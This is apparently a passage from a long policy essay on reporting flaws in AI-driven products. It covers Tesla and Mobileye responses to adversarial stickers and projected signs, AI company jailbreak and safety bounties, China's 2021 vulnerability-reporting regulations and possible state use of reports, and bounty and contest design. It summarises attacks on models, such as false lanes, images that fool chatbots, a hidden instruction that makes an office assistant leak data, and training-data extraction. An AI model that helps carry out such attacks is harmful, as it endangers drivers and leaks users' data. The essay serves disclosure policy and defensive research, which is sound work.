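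Mobileye went further than Tesla. The Israeli team had used a drone-mounted projector to show a Mobileye device a false speed limit, and the device notified the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. Many accounts quote Mobileye as replying that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest". Threatpost attributes the sentence to the researchers, who were recounting what Mobileye had told them. But almost the same words appear in Ars Technica's *Signs from above* as a reporter's summary of a conference call with the company's executives, so they are better read as a hostile paraphrase than as Mobileye's own statement.

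According to Ars Technica, Mobileye reserved the word "spoofing" for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognize as an attack. A street sign that a drone projected onto a building fell outside that definition, because a person could see that it was out of place. But the definition would cover stickers so faint that a driver doesn't notice them. So by Mobileye's standard, Keen's false lane was more plausibly a real attack than the Israeli team's projection was.

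The Israeli researchers didn't call their finding a bug either. Ben Nassi and colleagues write that phantoms "are definitely not bugs" and reflect a fundamental flaw in models that nobody trained to tell real objects from fake ones. They and the vendors agreed that there was no coding error to patch, but disagreed about whether a vendor should act anyway. Nassi conceded that "mitigating phantoms comes with a price." A car that ignores everything its other sensors can't confirm will miss some real hazards.

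McAfee, an American security company, received politer answers with the same result. Its researchers put a tiny sticker on a 35 mph speed limit sign, and the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85. Both cars sped up by 50 mph, MIT Technology Review reported. McAfee wrote that it told Tesla on September 27, 2019, and Mobileye on October 3, at least 90 days before going public. Both companies were grateful for the research but had no current plans to address the problem on the existing platform. Mobileye said that its newer cameras dealt with such cases. Tesla did not answer journalists' questions about the test, according to Fortune (2020).

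Tesla had less reason to act on McAfee's finding than on Keen's. Fortune notes that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and McAfee believed that Tesla's latest cars didn't depend on reading traffic signs. Tesla would have been repairing an old product that contained another company's part, whereas the network in Keen's case was Tesla's own and still in development.

The lane study from the University of California, Irvine is harder to use as a comparison. Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot, which Tesla doesn't make, so Tesla had nothing to respond to. The team was also not purely Western, because one of its six members worked at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

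On the public record, Tesla responded to both the Chinese and Israeli researchers by pointing to the role of an attentive driver, and it announced no fix for any of the three teams. If anything, it treated Keen more warmly than the others. The Israeli team's accounts mention no compliment from Musk. Several things besides nationality could explain the warmth. Keen had helped Tesla fix serious software flaws and was in its researcher hall of fame for 2016 and 2017. Tencent's stake in Tesla may also have mattered, and the South China Morning Post called it lucky for Musk that the researchers belonged to a shareholder's security team.

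Three teams are too few to rule out a small effect, and companies don't publish their internal discussions. Companies might also have been less receptive to a Chinese lab without a rich parent company or a record of useful reports. But Tesla's argument about stickers did not depend on who had placed them.

### What bug bounties accept

Tesla's 2019 position is now written into its rules. They exclude road markings but offer between $50,000 and $100,000 for running code remotely on a computer such as Autopilot's. They don't show whether Tesla introduced the exclusion before or after Keen's report.

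A researcher who tests road stickers today may also lack legal protection. On its *Product Security* page, as it stood in August 2026, Tesla promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police if they follow its guidelines. But the guidelines limit research to the "security mechanisms" of certain programs, Tesla-built control units and energy products, and forbid anything that compromises the safety of the vehicle or exposes others to an unsafe condition. The network that finds lane lines is not obviously a security mechanism, and a test that sends a car into an oncoming lane is risky even on a closed road. Tesla has good reasons for not wanting amateurs to try this near traffic, but its promise is least certain for the kind of testing that found the false lane.

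The large AI companies draw a similar line, but most of them make exceptions where a wrong output has consequences for security.

In October 2023, a month after the tests on Bard, Google published criteria that covered adversarial examples. It would accept an input that reliably made a security control misclassify something, if an attacker could exploit the error. It excluded wrong outputs with no plausible path to harm. A picture that slipped past Bard's filters might have met this standard, but the panda would not have. In October 2025 Google started a separate reward program for AI products, which pays up to $20,000 before bonuses for the most serious flaws. The program covers attacks that make an assistant change a victim's account or leak private data. Google asks users to report jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, through the product's feedback button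 instead. Google says fixing bad content takes long-term work on many reports, which doesn't fit a program that rewards individuals quickly.

Microsoft calls adversarial examples "input perturbation" in its severity ratings for AI systems, and counts them as vulnerabilities only if they have a specific security impact, such as exposing another user's data. The same picture could therefore reveal a critical vulnerability in an assistant that reads a company's files but none in a program that writes captions.

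OpenAI's security bounty, opened in 2023, excludes the content of a model's answers unless the problem also has a verifiable effect on the security of a service. In 2025 the company separately offered invited researchers $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat its models' biological safeguards. In March 2026 it opened a safety bounty for risks such as text from an outsider hijacking an AI agent, but again excluded general jailbreaks.

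Anthropic also separates security from model safety. Since 2024 it has paid selected researchers for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions at once, and in 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for one that got past the safeguards that stop its models from helping with weapons. It sends other complaints about harmful answers to its safety staff, not its security team.

None of these programs covers a model that is simply wrong. But the companies already pay for jailbreaks, so they can reward reports of model flaws when they want to. For jailbreaks, they choose a harm that worries them, set a clear standard for success and limit who may take part. Tesla could do the same for Autopilot, for example by paying for any inconspicuous object that makes a car leave its lane in a simulator, where nobody is in danger.

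### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a wider channel for reporting problems in general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots. The paper used "flaw" to cover security holes, safety problems and other unwanted effects, so a reporter would not have to argue that a problem was a "vulnerability" before anyone looked at the evidence.

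They made three recommendations. Researchers should submit standard reports that list the system and its version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates, and who it could affect. Companies should accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. A coordinating body should pass reports on to everyone affected, since a jailbreak or an adversarial image often works on several companies' models.

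With such a coordinator, the researchers who fooled four companies' chatbots with the same pictures would have needed to send only one report.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had proposed a related plan in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure* (2024), with an independent panel to decide disputed cases. Such a panel would have helped Keen. When Tesla called the false lane unrealistic, the lab could only print the reply and let readers judge. A panel could have asked Keen for its success rate and Tesla for evidence that drivers take over in time.

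The most practical reason for vendors to be wary is the number of reports they could receive. A program's code limits how many errors there are to find, but anyone can make a chatbot give a bad answer, and each complaint takes time to check. Even ordinary bounty programs struggle with this. The developers of Curl, the data-transfer program in which Tencent had found two flaws, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving many worthless reports written with AI. A standard form helps vendors sort reports, but also makes it easier to generate more of them.

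Flaws in chatbots are also hard to reproduce. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and its maker may replace the model before anyone reads the report. A single bad answer therefore proves little. Researchers would need to state how often a flaw occurs and in which version, which Keen did not do for its stickers. This is a higher standard for researchers, but vendors could hardly act on a report without these details.

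People also disagree about which outputs are flaws. They can agree that a panda is not a woman, but not always on whether a chatbot's answer about politics is biased or its refusal to answer is excessive. If the definition depends on the vendor's own policies, the vendor can narrow it, as with the stated-function test, but the vendor may face demands it considers mistaken if outsiders set the definition.

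The objection to sharing reports widely is more serious. A coordinator can withhold the details of an ordinary software flaw until a patch is ready, but a model flaw may have no complete fix. The coordinator then has to choose between keeping a known danger secret for a long time and spreading instructions for an attack that still works. The risk of sharing grows with the number of companies that receive the report, and some of them may be in countries whose governments could demand a copy.

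Private reporting of a model flaw has worked at least once, on a schedule like those used for ordinary software flaws. In 2023, researchers led by a team at Google DeepMind found that ChatGPT would start to reveal its training data, including personal details, if a user asked it to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later. OpenAI could block that request, but the model still contained the data.

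## Chinese reporting law and who learns of a flaw

When Keen Security Lab published its study of Tesla Autopilot in March 2019, reporting flaws to the Chinese government was voluntary. Since September 1, 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to a ministry within two days. A Western vendor that hears of a flaw from a Chinese lab now has reason to ask who else will learn of it before it is fixed.

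The duty comes from the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued together in July 2021. MIIT had asked for comments on an early draft in June 2019, three months after Keen's study, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019). *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, reprints the final text in machine translation. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, lists the regulations' duties in a table.

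### Who must report

Article 7 puts the two-day reporting duty on "network product providers", the companies that supply hardware or software in China. A provider that learns of a vulnerability in its product must verify it, arrange a fix and send the details to MIIT's platform. The report gives the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical features, potential harm and scope. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the provider must also tell that supplier immediately. MIIT's platform passes each report to a notification center under the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team.

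People who find a flaw have no such duty. Article 6 encourages them to tell the product's maker, and Article 10 encourages them to tell the state. Duan and Xie also list outsiders' reports to the state under "encouraged activities".

Some well-known accounts describe a stricter law than the text supports. Schneier's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) says that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) likewise says that companies and researchers must submit everything they discover. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a lawyers' guide, extends the two-day limit to network operators, although Article 8 requires operators only to verify and repair flaws in their systems. These accounts may still be closer than the text to what officials expect in practice.

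A provider that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $77,000 at 2021 exchange rates). Finders who break the rules on publication face a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, and the authorities can also close their websites or revoke their business licenses. These amounts come from Duan and Xie (2021) and may have changed, because China's legislature amended the underlying Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026).

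### What a lab may publish or send abroad

Article 9 contains the rules that matter most to a lab that wants to publish. The lab may not:

- publish a vulnerability before the maker offers a fix;
- publish it without also giving a repair or a preventive measure;
- publish details of flaws in systems that network operators are running;
- deliberately exaggerate the danger;
- release tools made for exploiting a flaw in ways that endanger network security;
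- publish during major national events without police approval;
- give an unpublished vulnerability to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

A lab that considers an early warning necessary has to discuss it with the maker and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. Those ministries then assess the case and publish the warning themselves.

The exception for makers still lets a Chinese lab report a flaw directly to Tesla, Google or Microsoft. Schneier agrees, though he reads the rest of the law more strictly. The text does not require the lab to tell MIIT first.

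However, the lab may not send an unpublished vulnerability to CERT/CC, the American coordinator that helps when a vendor doesn't respond. It also couldn't submit one to an international clearinghouse for AI flaws like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed. It may not even share one with a co-author at an American university. It is less clear whether the lab may report through a bug bounty run by an outside platform, such as Tesla's on Bugcrowd, because the regulations don't specify whether a maker's agent counts as the maker.

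In *Sleight of hand*, another Atlantic Council study, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) interpret the rule on tools as a ban on proof-of-concept code, which researchers write to show that a flaw is real. The translated wording is narrower, covering only tools made specifically for harmful use. But a cautious company might still withhold its proof-of-concept code, because the same code can often be used for harm.

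### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The distinction between those who find flaws and those who make products is less clear for a corporate security lab than for a lone researcher, because the lab's parent company usually makes products too. A case from late 2021 is an example.

On November 24, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. Log4j is a free component that programs use to record events, and by some estimates the flaw left a tenth of digital systems vulnerable. By December 9, Chen had warned the foundation that people were discussing the flaw on security forums. Later that month, MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information, apparently because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

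Alibaba Cloud had done nothing wrong by the usual standards of coordinated disclosure. Scott and colleagues could not establish which rule MIIT had applied. An anonymous source told them it was probably a clause in the partnership contract, though they thought the 2021 regulations would have fit equally well. Alibaba Cloud presumably used Log4j in its own services. If so, under Article 7 it counted as a provider with a flawed component and should have reported the flaw to MIIT within two days of finding it.

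The suspension therefore suggests that MIIT expects large technology companies to report serious flaws in foreign software, whatever the exact legal basis. A lab at Tencent, Baidu or Qihoo 360 would have good reason to take that expectation seriously. The suspension is only weak evidence that everyone who finds a flaw must report it.

### Three cases

The regulations clearly cover code flaws in Western AI frameworks. Suppose a Chinese lab finds that a malformed file can make Google's TensorFlow read memory it should not. The lab is allowed to tell Google. If its parent company supplies products that contain TensorFlow, the company must tell Google immediately and MIIT within two days. If the company doesn't use TensorFlow, the lab can choose whether to report the flaw to MIIT. Google might have a duty of its own, but Scott and colleagues found it unclear how the regulations apply to multinational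 companies with offices in China, or to open-source software.

It is less clear whether the regulations apply to the false-lane stickers, and the text does not settle the question. The regulations cover hardware and software, which would include a car, but they do not define a vulnerability or mention AI. A fooled lane detector fits every field in the required report, which supports including model flaws, but the rules can also be read as covering only flaws the maker can repair.

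If the stickers did count as a vulnerability, Tesla, which builds and sells cars in China, would have to send Keen's findings to MIIT within two days of receiving them. Keen could not publish until Tesla offered a fix, and Tesla called the attack in the 2019 study unrealistic. A vendor could therefore block publication indefinitely by not offering a fix, unless the ministries published a warning. If the stickers did not count, Keen could publish as it did in 2019, and nobody would have to tell MIIT.

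A chatbot's wrong description of a photograph is the least likely of the three to fall under the rules, because it usually gives an attacker nothing. That could change if the same technique got past a filter. Even then, an American company that didn't offer the chatbot in China would hardly count as a provider there. Baidu would count as one for ERNIE Bot, so the reporting duty would apply more clearly to the Chinese product in the 2023 tests than to the three American ones.

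| | Code flaw in a Western framework | False-lane stickers | Misdescribed photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the regulations | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| May the lab tell the foreign vendor? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who must tell MIIT? | Any provider in China whose product contains the flaw | Tesla, if the rules cover stickers | Probably nobody |
| May the lab publish before a fix? | No | Only if the rules don't cover stickers | Probably |

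MIIT's databases offer little evidence of whether the law covers flaws in AI models. In 2023, Cary and Del Rosso counted five specialized databases under MIIT's platform, for general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made government technology, mobile apps and connected vehicles. None was specifically for AI. The vehicle database is the closest fit for the stickers. Its expert group included a laboratory run by the Chinese security company Qi An Xin. The laboratory had posted attack methods against Tesla and other brands, and one of its posts was about deceiving driver-assistance systems. Some of the database's advisers therefore know about such attacks, but that doesn't show that a fooled model legally counts as a vulnerability.

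A database devoted to AI flaws would not by itself create a duty to report them, since the state also accepts voluntary reports. An official definition that included wrong outputs would settle whether they must be reported, as would a penalty for failing to report one.

### What the labs published afterwards

Most of the cases in the earlier sections predate the regulations. Even Keen's follow-up study on false lanes, presented in August 2021, came out a few weeks before the regulations took effect.

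Chinese researchers continued to publish attacks on models after that. In 2023 the group from Tsinghua University and RealAI released its attack on Bard with code and finished adversarial images, although Google had announced no fix. If the regulations covered such attacks, this would have broken the rule against publishing before a fix and perhaps the rule on tools. A year later, researchers from the same university and company published stronger attacks, including some on chatbots from Tencent and Alibaba. They evidently did not think the regulations prohibited this. But universities may interpret the law less cautiously than corporate labs do, and published papers can't show what other researchers withheld.

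In 2023, TensorFlow's advisories were still crediting Qihoo 360's team with finding code flaws, so the company kept reporting to Google after the law took effect. The advisories don't show whether it also told MIIT.

Scott and colleagues looked for a wider effect in records from Microsoft, Apple, Red Hat and two other technology suppliers. They found no consistent drop in Chinese contributions that they could attribute to the regulations. The sharpest fall was in Qihoo 360's reports to Microsoft, which almost stopped in July 2020, more than a year before the regulations took effect. The United States had recently put Qihoo 360 on its export blacklist, which Scott and colleagues considered the more convincing explanation. The first public draft of the reporting duty also dates from July 2020, so the timing alone can't rule out the Chinese law as a cause.

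A few people changing jobs can also shift these totals. When the researcher Yuki Chen left a Qihoo 360 team for Cyber Kunlun in 2020, Microsoft received fewer reports from the old team and more from the new one, according to Lawfare. Chen accounted for 62% of Cyber Kunlun's submissions.

The study by Scott and colleagues ended in 2022, too early to detect a slow change. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, wrote in December 2025 that the volume of Chinese disclosures to vendors and the wider security community was still declining. That trend covers software in general and may not hold for AI research, where academic careers depend on publishing.

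### Whether reports feed state hacking

The main Western objection to the regulations is that a flaw reported for repair may end up as a weapon. The argument has three steps:

1. MIIT receives reports of flaws that makers have not yet fixed.
2. MIIT shares those reports with organizations that carry out or support hacking.
3. Those organizations use the flaws in attacks.

#### Unfixed flaws reach MIIT

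A company that obeys the two-day limit will probably tell MIIT about a flaw before fixing it, since few vendors can finish a patch in two days. Cary and Del Rosso add that finders who are allowed to tell only the maker will send their discoveries to the company that has to inform MIIT. They call the result "near total collection" of vulnerabilities discovered in China.

A foreign vendor with no business in China has no clear duty to report flaws, and nobody outside the government knows how many companies comply. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign firms on a list of companies that report flaws in their own industrial control products. One foreign firm that submits such reports told them that it received none in return and that the number of reports it got from Chinese researchers had fallen significantly.

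#### MIIT shares them with hackers

The regulations require MIIT to share reports with CNCERT/CC, which runs a database whose technology partners can access vulnerability reports. Cary and Del Rosso found that those partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. They also found Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem, and a center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies both attack and defense.

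This is good evidence that organizations linked to hacking have access, but it doesn't show that any of them received a particular report. Cary and Del Rosso also found that CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred industrial control flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. They infer that MIIT was not telling vendors about the flaws, so no patches appeared and the database could not publish. But the numbers would also have dropped if MIIT had not been passing its reports to CNCERT/CC, in which case the reports would have gone no further by this route.

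State Security also receives flaws more directly, through a separate database that it runs. In 2023, 151 security companies supplied flaws to it. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership rules that these companies must submit at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. Of the 103 companies on the MIIT lists they obtained, 48 also supplied this database. A lab at one of those companies may therefore send flaws to the intelligence service under a membership agreement, whatever the 2021 regulations require.

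#### Hackers use them

The best evidence for this step predates the regulations. In 2017, after studying 300 flaws with unusual publication delays or links to Chinese hacking groups, Recorded Future concluded that State Security had probably held back some dangerous ones while assessing their use in operations. State Security's database then removed its historical data from its website, according to Cary and Del Rosso.

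For the period after 2021, they cite a 2022 report in which Microsoft called the regulations a "likely" cause of a rise in Chinese attacks using zero-days, flaws for which no patch exists. They concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Later counts don't show a steady rise. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* (2025) gives 12 reported zero-days used by China in 2023, five in 2024 and ten in part of 2025, out of 104 worldwide. The company suggests that China may be saving its best flaws for a crisis, or that outsiders are missing some attacks. Both explanations are possible, but almost any count could be made to fit the theory with them.

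Cary and Del Rosso argue that organizations with hacking teams would be negligent not to use the reports they can read, but they do not trace a single flaw reported to MIIT through to an attack. Their argument is a reasonable guess about how intelligence services behave, and probably the most that public evidence allows.

### Microsoft's limits on early warnings

Microsoft scaled back Chinese access to its Active Protections Program in 2025 because of a similar suspicion. The program gives security firms around the world details of flaws before Microsoft releases the patches, so that they can prepare defenses for their customers. In July of that year, hackers attacked organizations that used Microsoft's SharePoint software, and Microsoft blamed at least some of the attacks on Beijing. Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported that several security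 experts suspected a leak from the program.

Microsoft investigated a possible leak and restricted the program the same month. The limits apply to firms in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). These firms now get a general written description instead of sample attack code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

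The decision shows that a major vendor considers the reporting law a risk, but not that the law caused the SharePoint attacks. An employee could leak a warning without a legal duty to, and Microsoft published no finding that any employee had. The limits cover only the information Microsoft sends out, so they don't stop a Chinese lab from reporting a flaw to Microsoft. Microsoft loses nothing by accepting such a report, since the lab already knows about the flaw.

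### China's stated purpose and other governments' secrets

The regulations' stated purpose, in Article 1, is to prevent network security risks, and much of the text fits that purpose. Makers must repair flaws promptly and help their customers install the fixes. The regulations encourage bug bounties and forbid the illegal sale of vulnerabilities. Schneier thought the ban on telling outsiders abroad "just blocks the cyber-arms trade".

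Cary and Del Rosso doubt that early collection helps defenders much. They cite figures from the security company Mandiant, which put the average time from report to patch at nine days in 2018 and 2019. If a maker told MIIT on the second day and released a patch on the ninth, the government would have one week to use the information. But they say security firms with access to MIIT's reports could write rules for detecting attacks before a patch was ready, though they could not confirm that the firms have this access. Attackers would have the same short week, so the timing alone is weak evidence of China's motives.

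Other governments also keep flaws secret. American agencies review the serious vulnerabilities they find and decide case by case whether to tell the maker or keep them for hacking. Scott and colleagues note that Britain, Australia and Canada have published parts of similar procedures. The United States also acquires zero-days through a supply chain that Uren (2025) compares with China's. A Chinese official could fairly ask why an American vendor objects to China collecting vulnerabilities when the US government also collects them.

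The comparison weakens any claim that only China exploits unpatched flaws, but it does less to reassure vendors, because the two governments learn of flaws differently. American agencies mostly have to find or buy them, while Chinese law requires a company to hand over reports about its own products, including those it received in confidence. Scott and colleagues add that public documents explain little about how the American government handles flaws it learns of through information sharing. A Chinese lab might therefore also have doubts about where a report to an American company ends up.

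### Flaws that are already public

The argument about state hacking depends on secrecy, because a government gains from an early report by using the flaw before potential victims know about it. Once a lab has published a working attack on a model, as with the Bard attack, an intelligence service can read the paper, and a copy of the report adds little.

When they published their attacks, Keen left out the number and size of its stickers, and RealAI left out the pattern on its glasses. Keen's researchers also sent Tesla private material for the 2021 study. If Tesla had to forward material like that to MIIT, the government might receive a more useful description of the attack than the public did.

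An unpublished model flaw could be worth more to a hacker than a code flaw. A patch may make a code flaw useless within days of the report, but a vendor may need months to retrain a model and may still leave it open to a variation of the same attack. The vendor therefore can't respond to a leak with a faster patch, as it usually would. Publishing early would remove the government's advantage, but it would also give criminals the attack before the vendor had a defense.

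How much this matters depends on what the attack can do. An intelligence service has little use for an image of a panda that a chatbot identifies as a woman, and someone has to place stickers on a road in person. A hidden instruction that makes an office assistant leak a company's data, as in the Microsoft 365 Copilot case, would be far more useful, and an attacker could use it from anywhere. A Chinese company that found a similar flaw in an assistant it supplied to customers would struggle to argue that it had nothing to report to MIIT.

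## Bug bounties and competitions between parties with little trust

A Western vendor can't find out whether a Chinese lab has also reported a flaw to the Chinese government, and the lab can't be sure how the vendor will treat its report. They can still work together if neither has to rely on the other's unverified claims about anything important. Bug bounties, direct reports and competitions are all attempts to make this possible, with different results for software flaws and model flaws.

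### What makes a channel work without trust

A vendor doesn't need to trust a lab if it can repeat the lab's attack. With a software flaw this is usually simple, because a malformed file either crashes the program or doesn't. A model flaw may appear only some of the time. If an attack succeeds in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

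An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of showing up at least once in five runs. One that works a tenth of the time has only a 41% chance, and the vendor would need 29 runs to reach 95%. A vendor that tries five times and sees nothing could wrongly conclude that the lab made the attack up, so the two sides need to agree on the conditions and the number of runs before testing starts. Keen Security Lab gave no success rate for its false-lane attack, so Tesla could not have worked out from the published study how many runs a fair test required.

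The exchange should also reveal little beyond the flaw. The vendor wants to keep its source code and model parameters private, and the lab wants to keep its tools private. The lab also faces a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has seen it, and then he no longer needs to buy it. A lab that sends a full report to a bounty program has nothing left to bargain with. The organizers of Pwn2Own avoid this problem by having a team break into the product in front of judges before explaining the method in private. This order works less well for stickers on a road than for an exploit hidden in code, because anyone who sees the stickers can learn much of the method.

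Terms fixed in advance protect the lab from a vendor that changes its mind. Pwn2Own announces its prizes before the contest, according to *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), a study of Chinese hacking contests and bug bounties from ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies. At the Tianfu Cup, the main Chinese equivalent, a participant complained in 2019 that teams that broke the same product had to split the prize, so a team's reward depended on how many others succeeded. Bug bounties can also change, as when Microsoft cut or abolished rewards for some kinds of flaw in April and July 2020, as Scott and colleagues note. This could disappoint a researcher who had spent months looking for such a flaw.

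Finally, either side must be able to leave. A vendor can reject a report, and a lab can normally publish if the vendor does nothing. Google's researchers give other companies 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if someone is already exploiting it. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, sets a final limit of 180 days in its public programs. Chinese labs have been less able to leave since 2021, because Chinese rules forbid them to publish a vulnerability before the vendor offers a fix.

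A record of dates helps with all of this. Keen never published the date it sent Tesla its 2019 study, but a bounty platform would have recorded it automatically. A lab that reports directly to a vendor can publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the report without revealing its contents. The lab can later use the hash to prove that the report existed when the hash was published, though not that the vendor had received it.

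Some individual researchers may deserve more trust than their employers. Benincasa gives the example of He Qidan, who won at Pwn2Own with Keen at 22 and later became head of security at the online retailer Pinduoduo. In January 2021, He Qidan said he had left Pinduoduo because it wanted to involve him in unlawful acts, and Keen's founder publicly supported his account. Benincasa sees this as a sign of high ethical standards among China's leading hackers, but adds that nobody knows whether those standards extend to matters of national security. A foreign vendor can't judge that about a researcher it doesn't know, so it does better to rely on the terms of the bounty or competition.

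### The channels compared

Competitions are either product contests, where teams attack something people can buy, or contests on supplied models, where teams attack a model that no customer uses. In the second kind, the organizers either hand out the model or accept programs that attack it.

| | Bug bounty | Direct report | Product contest | Contest on supplied models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Anyone the vendor's terms allow | Anyone | Teams the organizer accepts | Teams the organizer accepts |
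| What they attack | Live products within scope | Whatever the lab chooses | Live products the organizer chooses | A model with no customers |
| Who learns of the flaw, and when | The vendor at once, the public later or never | The vendor first, the public when the lab publishes | The organizer and vendor get details after the attempt, the public sees only that it worked | The organizer at once, usually everyone after the contest |
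| Who pays | The vendor | Usually nobody | The organizer and sponsors | The organizer and sponsors |
| Who verifies | The vendor | The vendor, if it chooses to | Judges | A scoring program |
| Does a fix follow? | Usually, if the vendor accepts the report | Only if the vendor wants one | Usually, under a deadline | No, there is no product to fix |

In a bounty, the vendor decides whether a report is valid and pays if it is, so it has a reason to reject reports. Its main reason to be fair is that researchers talk to each other and will stop reporting to a vendor that cheats them. A contest avoids this conflict by giving the decision to judges, but the organizer chooses the targets months ahead, and a lab with a finding about any other product gets nothing.

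The product contest column describes Pwn2Own, whose organizers report each flaw to its vendor. Other contests may not report flaws to the vendor. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, said of flaws from Chinese contests that "we only see the results of it when it gets into the wild" (Insurance Journal, 2025). A contest that withholds the details from the vendor is worse for the vendor than no contest, because others have learned that a working attack exists.

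### The false lane in each channel

Tesla's bounty program is the natural place to report a flaw in a Tesla, but it paid nothing for the lane-detector flaw and now excludes road markings. A lab could still submit such a finding, but with no expectation of payment and no assurance that anyone would examine it. The exclusion would be reasonable for a program that covers only code, but Tesla offers researchers no other program for its lane detector.

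A product contest would probably reject the sticker attack as well. Pwn2Own has included Tesla cars since 2019, but teams must run their own code on the car's computers. In May 2025 the organizers added a category for AI, which also required code execution on products such as the servers that run language models, so fooling the model itself did not count. Under such rules, Keen could have entered the gamepad attack from the same 2019 study.

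Under this distinction, judges could accept one attack and reject another even though both moved a Tesla's wipers. In 2014, at a conference in China that Qihoo 360 sponsored, two students from Zhejiang University broke into a Model S and gained control of its door locks, horn and wipers, among other things. Judges could accept that attack but reject a later one in which Keen started a Tesla's wipers with a picture on a television.

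Organizers have practical reasons to require code execution. Judges can clearly confirm it in minutes on a parked car. To judge an attack that uses stickers to create a false lane, they would need a closed road and repeated drives, and they would have to decide how visible a sticker can be before it counts as an obstacle rather than a trick.

A contest on supplied models can settle that last point with a formula. The organizers could supply a lane detector and a set of road pictures, then rank entries by the score Jing and colleagues used in 2021. That score is the strength of the false lane divided by the visibility of the marking. A program could then check thousands of entries without a car. The best entry would show how little paint it takes to make the supplied detector see a false lane, but not whether Tesla's detector had the same weakness, since Tesla is unlikely to give its network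 to outsiders.

Google researchers organized a contest of this kind in 2017. Teams submitted programs that attacked or defended an image classifier, and the organizers ran them against each other on pictures the teams had not seen. A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks. The American organizers and the Chinese winners did not need to trust each other, because a program scored the entries. Yinpeng Dong, a member of the winning team, later led the study that fooled Google's Bard, using photographs from the same contest. For that study, in 2023, his group worked on a live product with no agreed rules. It published its attack within weeks and recorded no contact with Google.

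Keen used the remaining channel, reporting privately to Tesla and then publishing a video. This let the lab attack whatever it chose. But nobody independent checked the lab's claim or Tesla's answer, nobody paid the lab, and Tesla announced no fix. Publication gave the false-lane attack an audience it would not have had through any other channel, and that audience was the only pressure on Tesla.

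The simulator bounty suggested earlier would suit the false-lane attack best, though it doesn't exist yet. Outsiders would submit road markings to a simulator that runs Tesla's current software and returns only the car's path. Tesla would keep its network private, and the lab would know the rules in advance and get a repeatable result. If Tesla ignored a dangerous result, the lab could publish its documented score, as far as Chinese law allowed. The main weakness is that the lab would have to trust the simulator to behave like the car. Tesla could address this by repeating a few of the best entries on a test track with outside witnesses.

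### Keen's contest record and the 2018 limits

Keen's record shows how well contests can work between strangers. Its founder, Wang Qi, had been a technical leader at Microsoft's security response center in China. Chen Liang, one of the team's leading members, said he had shut himself in a rented room for two months before one contest to study the code of Windows, Flash and Safari. In 2013 the team broke into an iPhone at the mobile version of Pwn2Own. In 2014 it was the only Chinese team to win a prize at the main contest, according to Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Programs, Hacking Contests Power China's Cyber Offense*. Other Chinese teams soon followed, and Benincasa's figures show how quickly they came to dominate the main event.

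| Year | Paid to all teams | Paid to Chinese teams | Chinese share | Keen or Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $850,000 | $115,000 | 13% | $115,000 (Keen Team) |
| 2015 | $557,000 | $235,000 | 42% | $125,000 (Keen with a Tencent team) |
| 2016 | $460,000 | $315,000 | 68% | $182,500 (two Keen teams) |
| 2017 | $833,000 | $665,000 | 79% | $350,000 (all Tencent teams) |

Over the four years, Chinese teams won about half of the prize money. Keen also won $215,000 at the mobile contest in 2016 for attacks on Apple's iPhone 6S and Google's Nexus 6P. The vendors of the hacked products had no reason to favor a Chinese team over any other, but they received working attacks on their latest software.

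Keen had a harder time persuading companies at home. In 2014 it started its own contest, GeekPwn, for smart devices and later AI. Most of the Chinese manufacturers it invited refused because they feared damage to their reputations, and some tried to disrupt the first event. Vendors in general tend to distrust outside hackers, so a cold reply to a Chinese lab doesn't by itself show that the vendor objects to the lab's nationality.

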